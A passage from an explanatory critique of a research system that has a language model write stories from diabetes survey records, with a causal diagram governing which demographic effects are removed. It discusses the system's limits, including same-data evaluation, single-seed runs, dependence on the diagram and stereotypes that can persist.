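The method bypasses the model's implied distribution without changing it. The language model only has to repeat the facts in the record, and the stories retained between 98.7% and 99.99% of them. A user who asked the same model about their own risk of diabetes without this system would get the same errors as before.

The errors are also low because the researchers fitted the system to the same survey records they used to judge it, so the results don't show how well it would match new respondents. They generated each set of stories with only one random seed, and their margins of error leave out the variation between runs.

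What the system removes or keeps depends on the causal diagram. If race affects diabetes through neighborhood and the diagram omits neighborhood, the system will remove that influence as part of the direct effect, even if the user would have kept it. The system also treats all background variables together, so a user can't remove the part of a disparity that comes from age and keep the part that comes from sex. The survey's faults carry over as well, including differences between groups in how often doctors diagnose diabetes.

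Finally, the system controls only the facts in the record. Two characters with the same education, income and health can still differ in how sympathetic they seem, what they do for fun and whether their illness is presented as their fault. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes can remain even when the measured effects are gone, so someone still has to read the stories to check for them.
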